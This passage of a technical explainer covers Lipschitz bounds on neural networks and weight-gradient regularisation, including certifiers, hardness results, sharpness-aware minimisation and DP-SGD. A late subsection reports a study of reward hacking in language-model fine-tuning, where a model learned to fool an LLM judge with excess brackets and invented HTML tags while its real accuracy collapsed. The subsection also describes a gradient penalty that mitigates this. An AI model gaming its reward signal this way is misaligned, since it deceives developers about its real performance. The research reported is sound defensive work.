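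The safer bounds reduce certified accuracy very little. On an MNIST network at a radius of 0.3, Tobler and colleagues certified 95.40%, 0.01 points less than with the unverified code. On a CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 0.141, they certified 35.95%, 0.22 points less. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 one, after which certifying each output took about 8 milliseconds. The verified certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, which explains most of the gap between 35.95% and LipNeXt's 81.7% at the same radius. Its proof also assumes that the network's arithmetic is exact, but real networks round.

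LipNeXt has no such verified certifier. Brau and colleagues warn that because LipNeXt trains in reduced precision, whether its Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Other orthogonal layers have similar problems. Lai and colleagues found that the Newton iterations in LOT can produce non-orthogonal layers from a standard random initialisation, even in 64-bit arithmetic.

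## How loose are layer-by-layer bounds, and what do they cost?

A certificate based on the product of the layers' norms is valid even when that product is loose, but a loose product shrinks every certified radius. For example, suppose two layers multiply by the diagonal matrices diag(0.1, 1) and diag(1, 0.1). Each leaves one coordinate unchanged and cuts the other to a tenth, so each has norm 1 and the product bound is 1. Together they multiply both coordinates by 0.1, so the true constant is 0.1. Five such pairs in a row have a true constant of 0.00001, while the product bound is still 1. If the top two scores of this network differ by 0.00001, the certified radius is 0.000007 with the product bound and 0.7 with the true constant.

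The bound is loose here because it assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. *Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites published overestimates ranging from about a hundredfold to more than 10²⁰-fold and describes two further causes of the looseness.

A ReLU unit can be permanently off. The function ReLU(−1000 · ReLU(1000x)) is zero for every x, yet its product bound is one million.

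The constants that each layer adds, called biases, can also greatly affect how loose the bound is, although they do not appear in it. Consider a network with one input and 100 hidden units, whose output is the sum of ReLU(x + b) over the units with alternating signs. The product bound is 100 whatever the biases are, because it depends only on the weights. If the biases are 1, 2, 3, ..., 100, the units switch on one at a time as x rises, successive changes in slope cancel, and the slope never exceeds 1 in size. If the biases instead alternate between −1 and 1, so that all the units with a minus sign switch on before any with a plus sign, the slope reaches 50 in size.

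### Why the exact constant is out of reach

Ignoring biases, a ReLU network with one hidden layer computes M₂ · ReLU(M₁x). Its Jacobian around any input is M₂DM₁, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active hidden unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of M₂DM₁ over all the activation patterns that inputs can produce. With 100 hidden units, there can be 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰.

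Computing such a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it for every such network unless P = NP. Scaman and Virmaux proved this by starting from another NP-hard problem, minimising a concave quadratic function over the corners of a high-dimensional cube, and choosing M₁ and M₂ so that the network's constant gives the answer. Each on/off pattern corresponds to a corner of the cube.

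Approximating the constant is hard too. Jordan and Dimakis proved, under a standard complexity assumption, that no efficient algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network's description. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves the stronger result that, for networks with three layers of weights, approximating the constant within any factor is NP-hard. The proof starts from the fact that deciding whether a network with two layers of weights ever produces a positive output is NP-hard. Passing that output through one more ReLU gives a network that is zero everywhere if the output is never positive, and has a positive Lipschitz constant otherwise. An estimate within any factor must be exactly zero when the true constant is zero, so it would reveal whether the original network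 ever produces a positive output.

The same paper proves that the two-layer problem stays hard when the input has few dimensions, since the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to the input dimension. So unless P = NP, every efficient method that returns a valid upper bound is arbitrarily loose on some networks. Such a method can still give tight bounds on the networks people train.

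### Semidefinite programs

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, the best-known attempt to improve on the product bound. LipSDP uses the fact that a ReLU never reverses or enlarges a change in its input. If the input changes by a, the output changes by some b between 0 and a, so b(a − b) ≥ 0. The method works as follows for a network with one hidden layer.

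1. Take any two inputs that differ by Δx. Write a for the vector of changes going into the hidden units, which is W₁Δx, and b for the changes coming out. The output then changes by Δy = W₂b.
2. Give each hidden unit i a weight λᵢ ≥ 0.
3. Find the smallest γ for which some choice of these weights satisfies γ‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖² ≥ 2 · Σ λᵢbᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) for every Δx and every b.
4. The right-hand side is never negative for a real pair of inputs, so ‖Δy‖² ≤ γ‖Δx‖², and √γ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

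The third step treats b as a free vector, although in the network x determines it. This loses some accuracy but makes the problem tractable, because the condition now amounts to a certain matrix having no negative eigenvalues. Minimising a quantity under such a condition is a semidefinite program, which standard software solves in polynomial time.

For the layers diag(0.1, 1) and diag(1, 0.1) with a ReLU between them, the weights λ = (1, 0.01) give γ = 0.01 and a bound of 0.1, which is exact. The product bound cannot match this because it cannot treat the two units differently. LipSDP does not help with the bias example because its calculation does not use the biases. It returns the same bound for both networks, and that bound must be at least 50 to be valid for the second.

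On networks trained on MNIST, Fazlyab and colleagues report bounds that almost equal the true constant. These bounds take a lot of computation because the matrix has a row for every input and every hidden unit. The matrix is zero except between neighbouring layers. In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) used this pattern to split the condition into an equivalent set of smaller ones, which helps most in deep networks. Even so, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes methods of this kind as much less scalable than multiplying norms.

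### Local bounds and sampling

Another way to get a smaller constant is to bound the network only near one image. Suppose a hidden unit receives the value 2.0 at that image and its row of weights has length 3. Within a distance of 0.1, its value stays between 1.7 and 2.3, so the ReLU stays on and acts as the identity. A unit at −1.0 whose row has length 5 stays between −1.5 and −0.5, so it is off and can be dropped from the calculation. If every unit in the layer stays on or stays off, the network is linear within that distance of the image, and its local constant is the norm of a single matrix.

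The difficulty comes from units that could be either on or off within the ball, and larger balls have more of them. Jordan and Dimakis handle these units exactly by giving each one a yes-or-no variable in an optimisation problem, but the running time can grow exponentially with the number of such units. Faster methods bound the units' effect instead. A local bound also has to be recomputed for every image, whereas a global one is computed once.

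CLEVER, which Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues published in 2018, estimates the local Lipschitz constant by sampling. It draws batches of random points near an image and computes the gradient of the gap between two class scores at each point. It keeps the largest gradient norm from each batch, fits an extreme-value distribution to these maxima, and uses the upper end of the fitted distribution as its estimate of the constant. Dividing the gap at the original image by this estimate gives a robustness score.

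The score is an estimate, not a guaranteed bound, so it cannot support a certificate, though it may be useful for comparing ordinary networks. If the network is steep only in a region that fills one billionth of the ball, 500 batches of 1,024 sampled points have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting that region. Missing it makes the estimated constant too small and the score too large, yet an attacker following the gradient might reach it in a few steps. Ian Goodfellow argued in 2018 that gradient masking can cause the same error because it makes the sampled gradients uninformative.

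Sampling gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. For any two distinct inputs, the constant is at least the distance between their outputs divided by the distance between the inputs. Searching for the pair with the largest ratio tightens this lower bound, and the upper bound exceeds the true constant by at most the gap between the two bounds.

### A loose bound that training makes tight

Kuang and colleagues used such a search to test whether the product bound has to be loose. They trained networks to minimise

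loss + λ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖,

so that the crude bound itself is the penalty. They expected this to tighten the bound because the spectral norm depends only on a matrix's largest singular value. Training can raise the smaller singular values for free, and doing so lets it shrink the largest ones without changing what the network computes. The layers diag(0.1, 1) and diag(1, 0.1), for example, compute the same function as two copies of diag(0.316, 0.316), and the product of the norms falls from 1 to 0.1, the true constant. For deep networks with no activation functions, trained to compute the identity, Kuang and colleagues proved that the product is smallest exactly when all the nonzero singular values within each matrix are equal, and the bound is then exact.

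Their main test used MNIST and a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 128 units. Each unit's activation returned both the sine and the cosine of its input, so a change in the input that hardly affects one shows up in the other. They compared the product penalty, with λ = 0.01, with two older kinds of penalty. The lower bounds on the network's Lipschitz constant come from the steepest slope between two inputs found in 20 searches.

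| Penalty | Product bound | Lower bound | Ratio | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 187.3 | 59.0 | 3.18 | 98.30% |
| Frobenius norms | 36.0 | 18.1 | 1.99 | 98.42% |
| Sum over layers of spectral-norm terms | 11.2 | 9.2 | 1.22 | 98.51% |
| Product of spectral norms | 5.69 | 5.18 | 1.10 | 98.59% |

With the product penalty, the true constant lies between 5.18 and 5.69, so the product bound is at most 10% too high. The true constant also fell at least tenfold, from 59 or more to 5.69 or less. As expected, most singular values in each matrix clustered near the largest. For a much smaller network, trained on 120 flowers from the Iris dataset, both bounds were 5.84.

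Yoshida and Miyato's 2017 sum penalty came close to the product penalty, and Kuang and colleagues accept that tuning could account for the difference. Only the sum depends on how the layers divide the amplification, which was Gouk and colleagues' objection to it. The product therefore favours some functions over others without favouring one way of writing the same function, apart from how it treats directions within a layer. The two penalties have similar gradients when the layer norms already match.

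The result is not fully general. When Kuang and colleagues penalised the ℓ∞ version of the bound, it was up to 3.4 times the steepest slope they found, and the ℓ1 version was up to 2.2 times. Some of that gap may arise because the search can miss the steepest pair of inputs. All of the tests used small networks and easy datasets, and nobody has shown the same tightness for an ordinary architecture at the scale of ImageNet.

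Certificates can be loose even when the global constant is tight. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the network trained with the product penalty was certified on 68.4% of test images and withstood a 40-step attack on 95.1%. The steepest slope anywhere in the input space limits every certificate, and the network is probably flatter around most images. Still, the product bound certified no images at this radius for the network trained without the penalty.

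### Exact and approximate expressiveness

Penalising the product leaves the network free to trade it against the loss. Fixing every layer's norm at 1 is stricter, and with ReLU activations it excludes some very simple functions. The absolute value |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the usual way to build it is

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

A two-layer ReLU network can compute |x| by turning x into (x, −x) in the first layer and adding the two results in the second. Both layers have norm √2, so the product bound is 2, although the Lipschitz constant of |x| is 1. Dividing each layer by √2 brings the norms to 1, but the network then computes |x|/2. Ten of these rescaled networks in a row would shrink the signal by a factor of 1,024.

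Cem Anil, James Lucas and Roger Grosse proved in 2019 that no other arrangement of norm-1 layers and ReLUs gives exactly |x|. The slope of |x| has size 1 on both sides of zero, so every layer must preserve the full size of any change in x. A ReLU that is switched off blocks any change in its input. The network can therefore only switch off units whose inputs don't change with x, which makes its output a straight line, unlike |x|.

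Anil and colleagues replaced the ReLU with GroupSort, which divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values within each group. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the length of any small change to them. With groups of two, a network can compute the absolute value in three steps.

1. Turn x into (x, −x)/√2. This layer has norm 1.
2. Sort the pair in descending order, which gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2.
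3. Take the first entry minus the second and divide by √2. This layer also has norm 1, and the result is |x|.

They also proved that GroupSort networks with norm-constrained layers can approximate every real-valued Lipschitz function on a bounded region. The proof relies on taking the maximum or minimum of two networks' outputs. If the family contains, for any two inputs, a network with the right values at both, then combining enough of these networks through maxima and minima gives a close approximation across the whole region. Brau and colleagues point out that the result holds for ℓ∞ distances and does not transfer easily to ℓ2. One reason is that running two networks side by side does not increase the largest change in any single output, but it can increase the ℓ2 length of the change by a factor of √2, as the inequality for joined functions in Luo and colleagues' review shows.

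Residual connections also solve the problem for ReLUs. The convex potential layer described earlier computes |x| exactly, as x + 2 · ReLU(−x), because the residual connection preserves the signal where the ReLU outputs zero. In 2025 Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLUs can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region. In 2026 Brau and colleagues described the case of several outputs as unknown.

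Goujon (2026) settled the question in November in *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks*. Ordinary ReLU networks without residual connections can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function, with any number of outputs, to any tolerance on any bounded region, even when every weight matrix has spectral norm at most 1. Goujon found the construction with help from a large language model, and the proof checker Lean has verified it.

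The theorem does not contradict the fact that these networks cannot represent |x| exactly, because they can come arbitrarily close to |x| without equalling it. The proof takes a finite set of sample inputs x with target outputs y and has to move each pair (x, 0) to (0, y), which is like a 90-degree turn. The building blocks cannot make this turn without shrinking the signal, and a single step would shrink it to nothing. Goujon splits the turn into J equal steps, each of which shrinks the signal by a factor of cos(90°/J). The total factor is 0.5 for 2 steps, 0.88 for 10 and 0.988 for 100. Because both the network and the target function are 1-Lipschitz, a close match on a dense enough set of samples guarantees a close match everywhere.

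Each step takes many layers, and the theorem does not limit depth or width or address whether gradient descent can find such a network. In practice the activation still makes a difference. In Kuang and colleagues' MNIST tests with the product penalty, the ReLU network had an upper bound of 6.37 and certified 54% of the test images at a radius of 0.5, while a network using the absolute value had a bound of 5.00 and certified 78%. Their test accuracies were almost the same, at 98.25% and 98.34%.

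### Does smoothness have to cost accuracy?

The networks with the best certificates still classify fewer clean images correctly than unconstrained ones. LipNeXt, for example, classifies 57.0% correctly on ImageNet. Researchers have attributed this gap to the bounds, the data, the training objective and the number of parameters.

In 2018, Todd Huster, Cho-Yu Jason Chiang and Ritu Chadha agreed that a small Lipschitz constant could in principle make a classifier robust, but argued that the usual bounds on the constant exclude useful functions such as |x|. Goujon's theorem answers the mathematical part of this objection for ℓ2, though the networks it requires may be impractically deep. The objection still holds for ℓ∞, since Goujon cites a proof that ReLU networks with ℓ∞ norm constraints cannot approximate some 1-Lipschitz functions.

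Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues proved in 2020 that a classifier can be both accurate and smooth if the classes are separated. If a cat and a dog photograph were almost identical, no smooth function could separate them by a wide margin. But on CIFAR-10, they found that the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images of different classes was 0.21, almost seven times the usual attack size of 8/255, or 0.031. To construct the classifier, let 2r be the smallest distance between classes, score each class by the distance from the input to its nearest member, divided by r, and choose the class with the lowest score. These scores have a Lipschitz constant of 1/r. At an image of class y, the score for y is 0 and every other score is at least 2. Moving the image by less than r keeps the score for y below 1 and all the others above 1, so the prediction does not change.

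The proof requires knowing where every member of every class lies, but a learner has only a training set. Measuring distances to the training images instead gives the nearest-neighbour classifier, which on raw pixels gets well under half of the CIFAR-10 test images right. Yang and colleagues showed that robust and accurate classifiers exist for these datasets, but left open how to learn one from 50,000 examples.

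In 2022 Louis Béthune and colleagues argued that much of the loss in accuracy comes from the training objective. They noted that a Lipschitz constraint alone does not limit how a network can classify its inputs. Dividing each weight matrix of any ReLU network by its norm, and rescaling the biases to match, gives every layer a norm of at most 1. This shrinks all the scores by the same factor, so each input's highest-scoring class stays the same. AlexNet could be made 1-Lipschitz in much this way without changing its accuracy, but its margins would be hundreds of thousands of times smaller and its certificates worthless.

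The constraint starts to affect accuracy when training also demands wide margins. The temperature T, which divides the scores in the loss, sets the strength of this effect. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network with two classes classifies one image correctly with a margin of 0.3 and misclassifies another, with the wrong class ahead by 0.1. The loss pushes on each image's margin with a strength equal to 1/T times the probability that the network gives to the wrong class.

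| Temperature | Push on the correct image | Push on the misclassified image |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| T = 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.88 |

At temperature T = 1, the loss gives almost as much weight to widening a margin that is already positive as to correcting a mistake. A network without a Lipschitz constraint can avoid this by scaling up its scores, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. At T = 0.05, nearly all the weight is on correcting mistakes, which favours clean accuracy. Brau and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which a higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy. LipNeXt loses clean accuracy when trained for a larger radius, which is consistent with this explanation. Lowering the temperature does not remove the trade-off, because it recovers clean accuracy by accepting narrower margins. The argument leaves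 open whether one network can have both wide margins and high accuracy on new images.

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that part of the answer depends on size. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n training examples with d input dimensions, and fits them better than the noise in the labels should allow. Then, for a broad class of data distributions and up to constants and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant is at least

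√(nd/p).

To fit n noisy labels at all takes roughly n parameters, and to fit them smoothly takes roughly n·d.

A fixed function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant when d is large and the inputs are spread over a sphere of radius 1, because its values rarely differ from their average by much more than L/√d. The chance that it matches one random label of +1 or −1 is therefore about e^(−d/L²), ignoring constants, and the chance that it matches n independent ones is about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters of moderate size can represent only about e^p noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to match all the labels only if p is at least about nd/L², or equivalently if L is at least about √(nd/p).

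For CIFAR-10, n·d is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. For ImageNet it is about 1.28 million × 150,528, or 193 billion, which is almost a hundred times the 2 billion parameters of the largest LipNeXt. These numbers are only rough guides, because photographs do not fill pixel space and the dimension that matters is probably much smaller than the number of pixels.

The theorem also applies only to models that fit label noise. A smooth network too small to do that must leave some labels unfitted. This doesn't reduce its accuracy on new images if those labels are wrong, but it does if they belong to rare but genuine cases, such as an unusual breed of dog. Yang and colleagues' distance-based classifier illustrates the count, because computing its scores from a training set requires storing all n images with d numbers each.

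## What does penalising the weight gradient do?

All the methods so far limit how much a network's output changes when its input changes. A weight-gradient penalty limits how much the training loss changes when the weights change and the data stay the same. The objective is

loss(θ) + (γ/2) · ‖∇_θ loss(θ)‖²,

where loss(θ) is the average loss over the training data, or over the current batch, and γ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. Some authors leave out the ½, which only rescales γ. The objective favours weights from which a small step in any direction barely changes the loss, the property known as flatness. Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe this as a small local Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the weights.

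The weight-gradient penalty usually measures the gradient of the average loss, so the gradients of different examples can cancel, whereas the input-gradient penalty measures a separate gradient for each image.

### A model with two weights

*Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) uses a model that predicts y as a·b·x, where a and b are the weights, with a loss of (y − abx)²/2 on one example. If x = 1 and y = 1, every pair of weights whose product is 1 fits perfectly, including (1, 1) and (4, 0.25). Raising b by 0.1 changes the prediction to 1.1 at the first pair, giving a loss of 0.005, and to 1.4 at the second, giving a loss of 0.08. The loss is therefore much flatter around (1, 1).

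The gradient is zero at both pairs, and so is the penalty, so the penalty acts earlier, while the loss is still falling. In this model, the squared length of the gradient is 2(a² + b²) times the loss. For the same remaining loss, the penalty is therefore about eight times as large near (4, 0.25) as near (1, 1), which steers training towards the flatter fit.

Weight decay also favours (1, 1) here, because it penalises a² + b² directly. But its penalty doesn't depend on the data, so it keeps shrinking the weights even when the fit is perfect. Adding 0.05·(a² + b²) to the loss makes training settle where a·b = 0.9, so the model predicts 0.9 instead of 1. The gradient penalty doesn't move the model away from a perfect fit.

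Gradient clipping shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length but leaves the objective unchanged. At the weights (2, 1), the gradient is (1, 2), with length 2.24. Clipping it to length 1 gives (0.45, 0.89), a shorter step in the same direction.

### Training with one extra gradient

The gradient of the penalty is γ·Hg, where g is the weight gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. For a network with a million weights, H has a trillion entries, but training needs only the product Hg, which can be approximated from two ordinary gradients.

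1. Compute g at the current weights θ. In the two-weight model at (2, 1), g = (1, 2).
2. Move uphill to θ + r·g, where r is a small number. With r = 0.1, the new weights are (2.1, 1.2).
3. Compute the gradient g′ there, on the same batch. Here g′ = (1.82, 3.19).
4. Return to θ and update it with g + γ·(g′ − g)/r in place of g. With γ = 0.05, this is (1.41, 2.60).

In this example, (g′ − g)/r is (8.24, 11.92), while the exact Hg is (7, 11). The two differ because the finite difference averages the curvature along the uphill step instead of measuring it at θ.

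Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, calculated that each layer of a fully connected network needs about three matrix multiplications per training step without the penalty, six with the finite difference and nine with double backpropagation. Finite differences also gave better test accuracy than double backpropagation on CIFAR-10, with the best results at a fairly large r of about 0.1. The approximation's advantage over the exact penalty suggests that a smaller gradient norm is not the only source of the benefit.

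Penalising the weight gradient requires a second gradient, which doubles the computation of ordinary training. *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025) reduces this overhead by penalising only a few layers, chosen during training.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020). SAM looks for weights whose worst neighbour still has a low loss:

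minimise over θ the maximum, over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ, of loss(θ + δ).

This is adversarial training with the perturbation δ added to the weights instead of the image. The same linear approximation applies. For small ρ, the worst δ has length ρ and points along g, so the objective is approximately

loss(θ) + ρ · ‖∇_θ loss(θ)‖.

To first order, SAM penalises the unsquared norm of the weight gradient. In practice, it computes the gradient at θ + ρ·g/‖g‖, where g is the gradient at θ, and uses that new gradient to update θ.

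Zhao and colleagues set the strength of the penalty, λ, separately from the distance ρ. Their update is (1 − λ/ρ)·g + (λ/ρ)·g′, where g′ is now the gradient at SAM's perturbed weights, and setting λ = ρ gives SAM. On CIFAR-100, a 28-layer WideResNet misclassified 18.99% of test images after ordinary training, 16.53% with SAM and 16.02% with a tuned λ. VGG16, an older and simpler network, misclassified 28.78%, 28.62% and 28.48%. When random squares were masked out of the training images, ordinary training of VGG16 was slightly better than either method. The method has one more setting to tune than SAM, which may account for some of its lead. In Karakida and colleagues' experiments with the squared penalty, the best settings lay close to γ = r, where the update is simply g′, as in SAM but without the rescaling of g.

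Flooding, a related method from Takashi Ishida and colleagues, stops the training loss from falling below a chosen level by reversing the update whenever the loss is below it. With learning rate η, a step up followed by a step down moves the weights from θ to θ + ηg and then to θ − η(g′ − g), where g and g′ are the gradients before and after the step up. Karakida and colleagues pointed out that the net change is the finite-difference penalty term, so flooding reduces the gradient norm without computing it.

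### Ordinary gradient descent already has a weak penalty

Barrett and Dherin showed that gradient descent with learning rate h approximately follows the smooth downhill path of a different function,

loss(θ) + (h/4) · ‖∇_θ loss(θ)‖².

The argument compares the jumps of gradient descent with a path that turns continuously as the slope changes.

1. A continuous path that always moves along −g covers −h·g + (h²/2)·Hg in time h, ignoring smaller terms. The second part arises because the gradient changes along the way.
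2. A gradient descent step is −h·g, so it differs from the path by −(h²/2)·Hg.
3. A continuous path can match the step if its velocity has an extra term, −(h/2)·Hg.
4. The gradient of ‖g‖² is 2Hg, so this extra term is minus the gradient of (h/4)·‖g‖².

For the loss θ²/2, starting at θ = 1 with step size h = 0.1, one step of gradient descent moves to 0.9. Over the same time, the continuous path of the original loss reaches 0.9048, and that of the modified loss reaches 0.9003.

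If this effect matters, larger learning rates should lead to flatter minima, and Barrett and Dherin found that they did in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Because the learning rate also affects training in other ways, they ran a control in which they explicitly added the penalty when training a residual network on CIFAR-10, and its test accuracy rose.

The proof covers gradient descent on the full training set with a moderate learning rate. It does not explain how training might escape a poor local minimum, because every local minimum of the loss is also a local minimum of the modified loss. Rosca (2023), in *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training*, found that the modified path also does not reproduce the oscillation and instability of gradient descent at high learning rates. For example, with the loss θ²/2 and h = 1.5, a gradient descent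 step from θ = 1 overshoots the minimum to −0.5, while the modified path reaches 0.07 and never crosses zero.

### Does flatness improve accuracy on new data?

The main reason to seek flat minima is the hope of better accuracy on new data, a connection Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber made in 1997. As functions of the weights, the loss on new data and the loss on the training data differ slightly. If the weights sit at the bottom of a narrow valley in the training loss, a small shift of the valley raises the loss sharply, while in a wide valley the same shift raises it only a little. The lower test errors of SAM and the gradient penalty are consistent with this explanation, but they do not show that flatness is the cause.

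Researchers define flatness in different ways, and the definitions can disagree. *Gradient Norm Aware Minimization Seeks First Order Flatness and Improves Generalization* (2023) compares SAM's measure, which uses the worst loss at nearby weights, with one based on the gradient norm there. In one of its examples, the valley that is flatter by SAM's measure has the larger error on new data. Flatness can also differ between networks that behave identically. The weights (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) make the same prediction for every x, so the first pair is flatter but no more accurate.

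Zhao and colleagues reason that a shorter gradient means a flatter minimum, because the local Lipschitz constant of the loss approaches the length of the gradient as the neighbourhood shrinks. But the gradient is zero at every smooth minimum, so its length there doesn't distinguish flat minima from sharp ones. The penalty can favour flat minima only through its effect on the path of training, or because individual batches still have nonzero gradients.

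Whether a change of path matters depends on the model. In linear regression with squared error, the penalty makes the weights take a different path to the same solution. Ordinary and penalised updates both add combinations of the training inputs to the weights, and such updates can reach only one perfect fit.

Karakida and colleagues then analysed a model in which the path does matter, a linear model with each coefficient written as a difference of two squares. When there are more coefficients than examples, many perfect fits exist, and the size of the initial weights influences which one training finds. Small initial weights favour sparse solutions, in which few coefficients are far from zero. They proved, under assumptions about convergence, that the gradient penalty has the same effect as starting from smaller weights, and that a moderate uphill step r strengthens the effect. In tests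 with 100 coefficients and 50 examples, the penalty lowered the test loss. But the data came from a sparse rule, so a preference for sparse solutions was bound to help.

### Reducing reward hacking in language models

The penalty is now applied in reinforcement learning, which developers use to fine-tune language models. The model writes several replies to a prompt, a reward function scores them, and the update makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The true reward, the one people want, is often hard to compute, so training uses a proxy, such as a reward model fitted to human preferences, a rule that checks the answer and its format, or another language model acting as a judge. Reward hacking occurs when training exploits errors in the proxy, raising the proxy reward but not the true reward.

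The usual safeguard is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's replies have moved, as a probability distribution, from those of the starting model. It also limits how much the model can learn. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replace it with a penalty on the weight gradient of the expected reward J:

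maximise J(θ) − γ · ‖∇_θ J(θ)‖².

The idea is that reward hacking often finds narrow peaks of the proxy reward, such as odd formatting that confuses a judge.

1. The penalty favours weights around which the expected reward is flat, as in ordinary training.
2. A small change in the weights shifts the model's replies slightly. If no small change in the weights reduces the expected reward by much, then no small shift in the replies does either. Similar replies therefore rarely get very different scores from the proxy.
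3. If the true reward changes gradually, two similar replies must have similar true rewards. A proxy that scores them very differently is wrong about them, so a policy that rarely produces such pairs avoids one kind of proxy error.

Ackermann and colleagues turn the third step into an inequality. Suppose that the true reward has Lipschitz constant L, and call a pair of replies sharp if the replies are within a distance δ of each other but the proxy's scores for them differ by more than K, where K > Lδ. Let P be the share of sharp pairs among the model's replies. The Bradley–Terry loss measures how badly a reward function predicts which of two replies people prefer. The proxy's loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

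2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

For K = 2 and Lδ = 0.5, the expression is 0.13·P. If one pair in ten is sharp, the excess loss is at least 0.013.

The inequality gives only a lower bound on the proxy's error. Removing every sharp pair brings the bound to zero, but the proxy can still be inaccurate. The second step also needs assumptions that language models do not satisfy. Replies must be points in a continuous space, spread around an average reply in a bell curve of fixed shape, and the proxy must vary smoothly between them. Language models produce discrete words, so Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, for instance with the model's internal representations. They also concede that in mathematics the true reward may not be continuous, because only one answer is right.

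They first tested the link between flatness and accuracy on a summarisation task, using a stronger reward model as the "true" reward. They kept the KL penalty but repeatedly reset its reference point to the current model, a technique known as reference resets. After each reset, the gradient norm jumped and the reward rose quickly. The gradient norm then fell, along with the proxy's Bradley–Terry loss and the sharpness of the reward around the weights. Resets raised the share of summaries that beat a reference summary from 62.2% to 78.1% for a 1-billion-parameter model, but made almost no difference for the strongest of the four models.

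The table shows results for the explicit gradient penalty on Qwen 2.5 models. AlpacaFarm is a set of general instructions, scored by the percentage of replies that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to a reference reply. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, scored by the percentage of test problems answered correctly. The judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that could see the correct answer.

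| Task and reward | Parameters | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, rules | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, rules | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
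| GSM8K, judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The last row shows the clearest case of reward hacking. Training the larger model against the judge without a penalty reduced the share of problems it solved from 37.5% to 1.9%. In the matching run with the smaller model, the judge's scores rose sharply while real accuracy fell, because the model had learned to fool the judge with excess brackets and invented HTML tags. Its gradient norm rose when the hacking began.

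A milder problem appeared on MATH, a harder dataset, with a rule-based reward. Without a penalty, accuracy on the hardest fifth of questions fell from 15.2% after 250 training steps to 14.3% after 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest questions rose from 87.0% to 87.9%. With the penalty, accuracy on the hardest questions rose from 15.4% to 16.2%.

The extra gradient adds little to the training time here because generating the replies takes most of it. On MATH, generating a batch of replies took 7.4 seconds, and the penalty lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds. Ackermann and colleagues reused the same replies for both gradients, which introduces a small bias. In the mathematics experiments they set both γ and r to 0.001, so the update was the gradient at the perturbed weights, apart from clipping.

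The evidence comes only from models that are small by current standards. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the strength of either penalty for the mathematics tasks, so the KL penalty might do better with tuning. Reference resets slightly outperformed the gradient penalty with the most accurate of three reward models.

Ackermann and colleagues also state a more basic limit, which is that the penalty steers training away from sharp peaks of the proxy, but a proxy can also be wrong across a broad, flat region. In that case, the penalty could encourage reward hacking, and a low gradient norm would be falsely reassuring. They did not see this in their experiments. But gradients are small in flat regions whether the proxy is right or wrong there, so they can't be used to tell the two cases apart during training.

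### Bounding the weight gradient for privacy

Some applications need a guaranteed limit on the weight gradient of every example, which a penalty on the average cannot provide. One is differential privacy, which requires that adding or removing one training example only slightly change the probability of any training outcome. The usual method, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient to a maximum length C, averages the clipped gradients, and adds random noise proportional to C divided by the batch size to hide the influence of any one example.

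Clipping requires computing per-example gradients, which takes extra time and memory, and searching for a good value of C. It also biases the average gradient, because it shortens some gradients but not others. In *DP-SGD Without Clipping*, Béthune, Masséna and colleagues (2023) instead build the network so that no example can have a large weight gradient.

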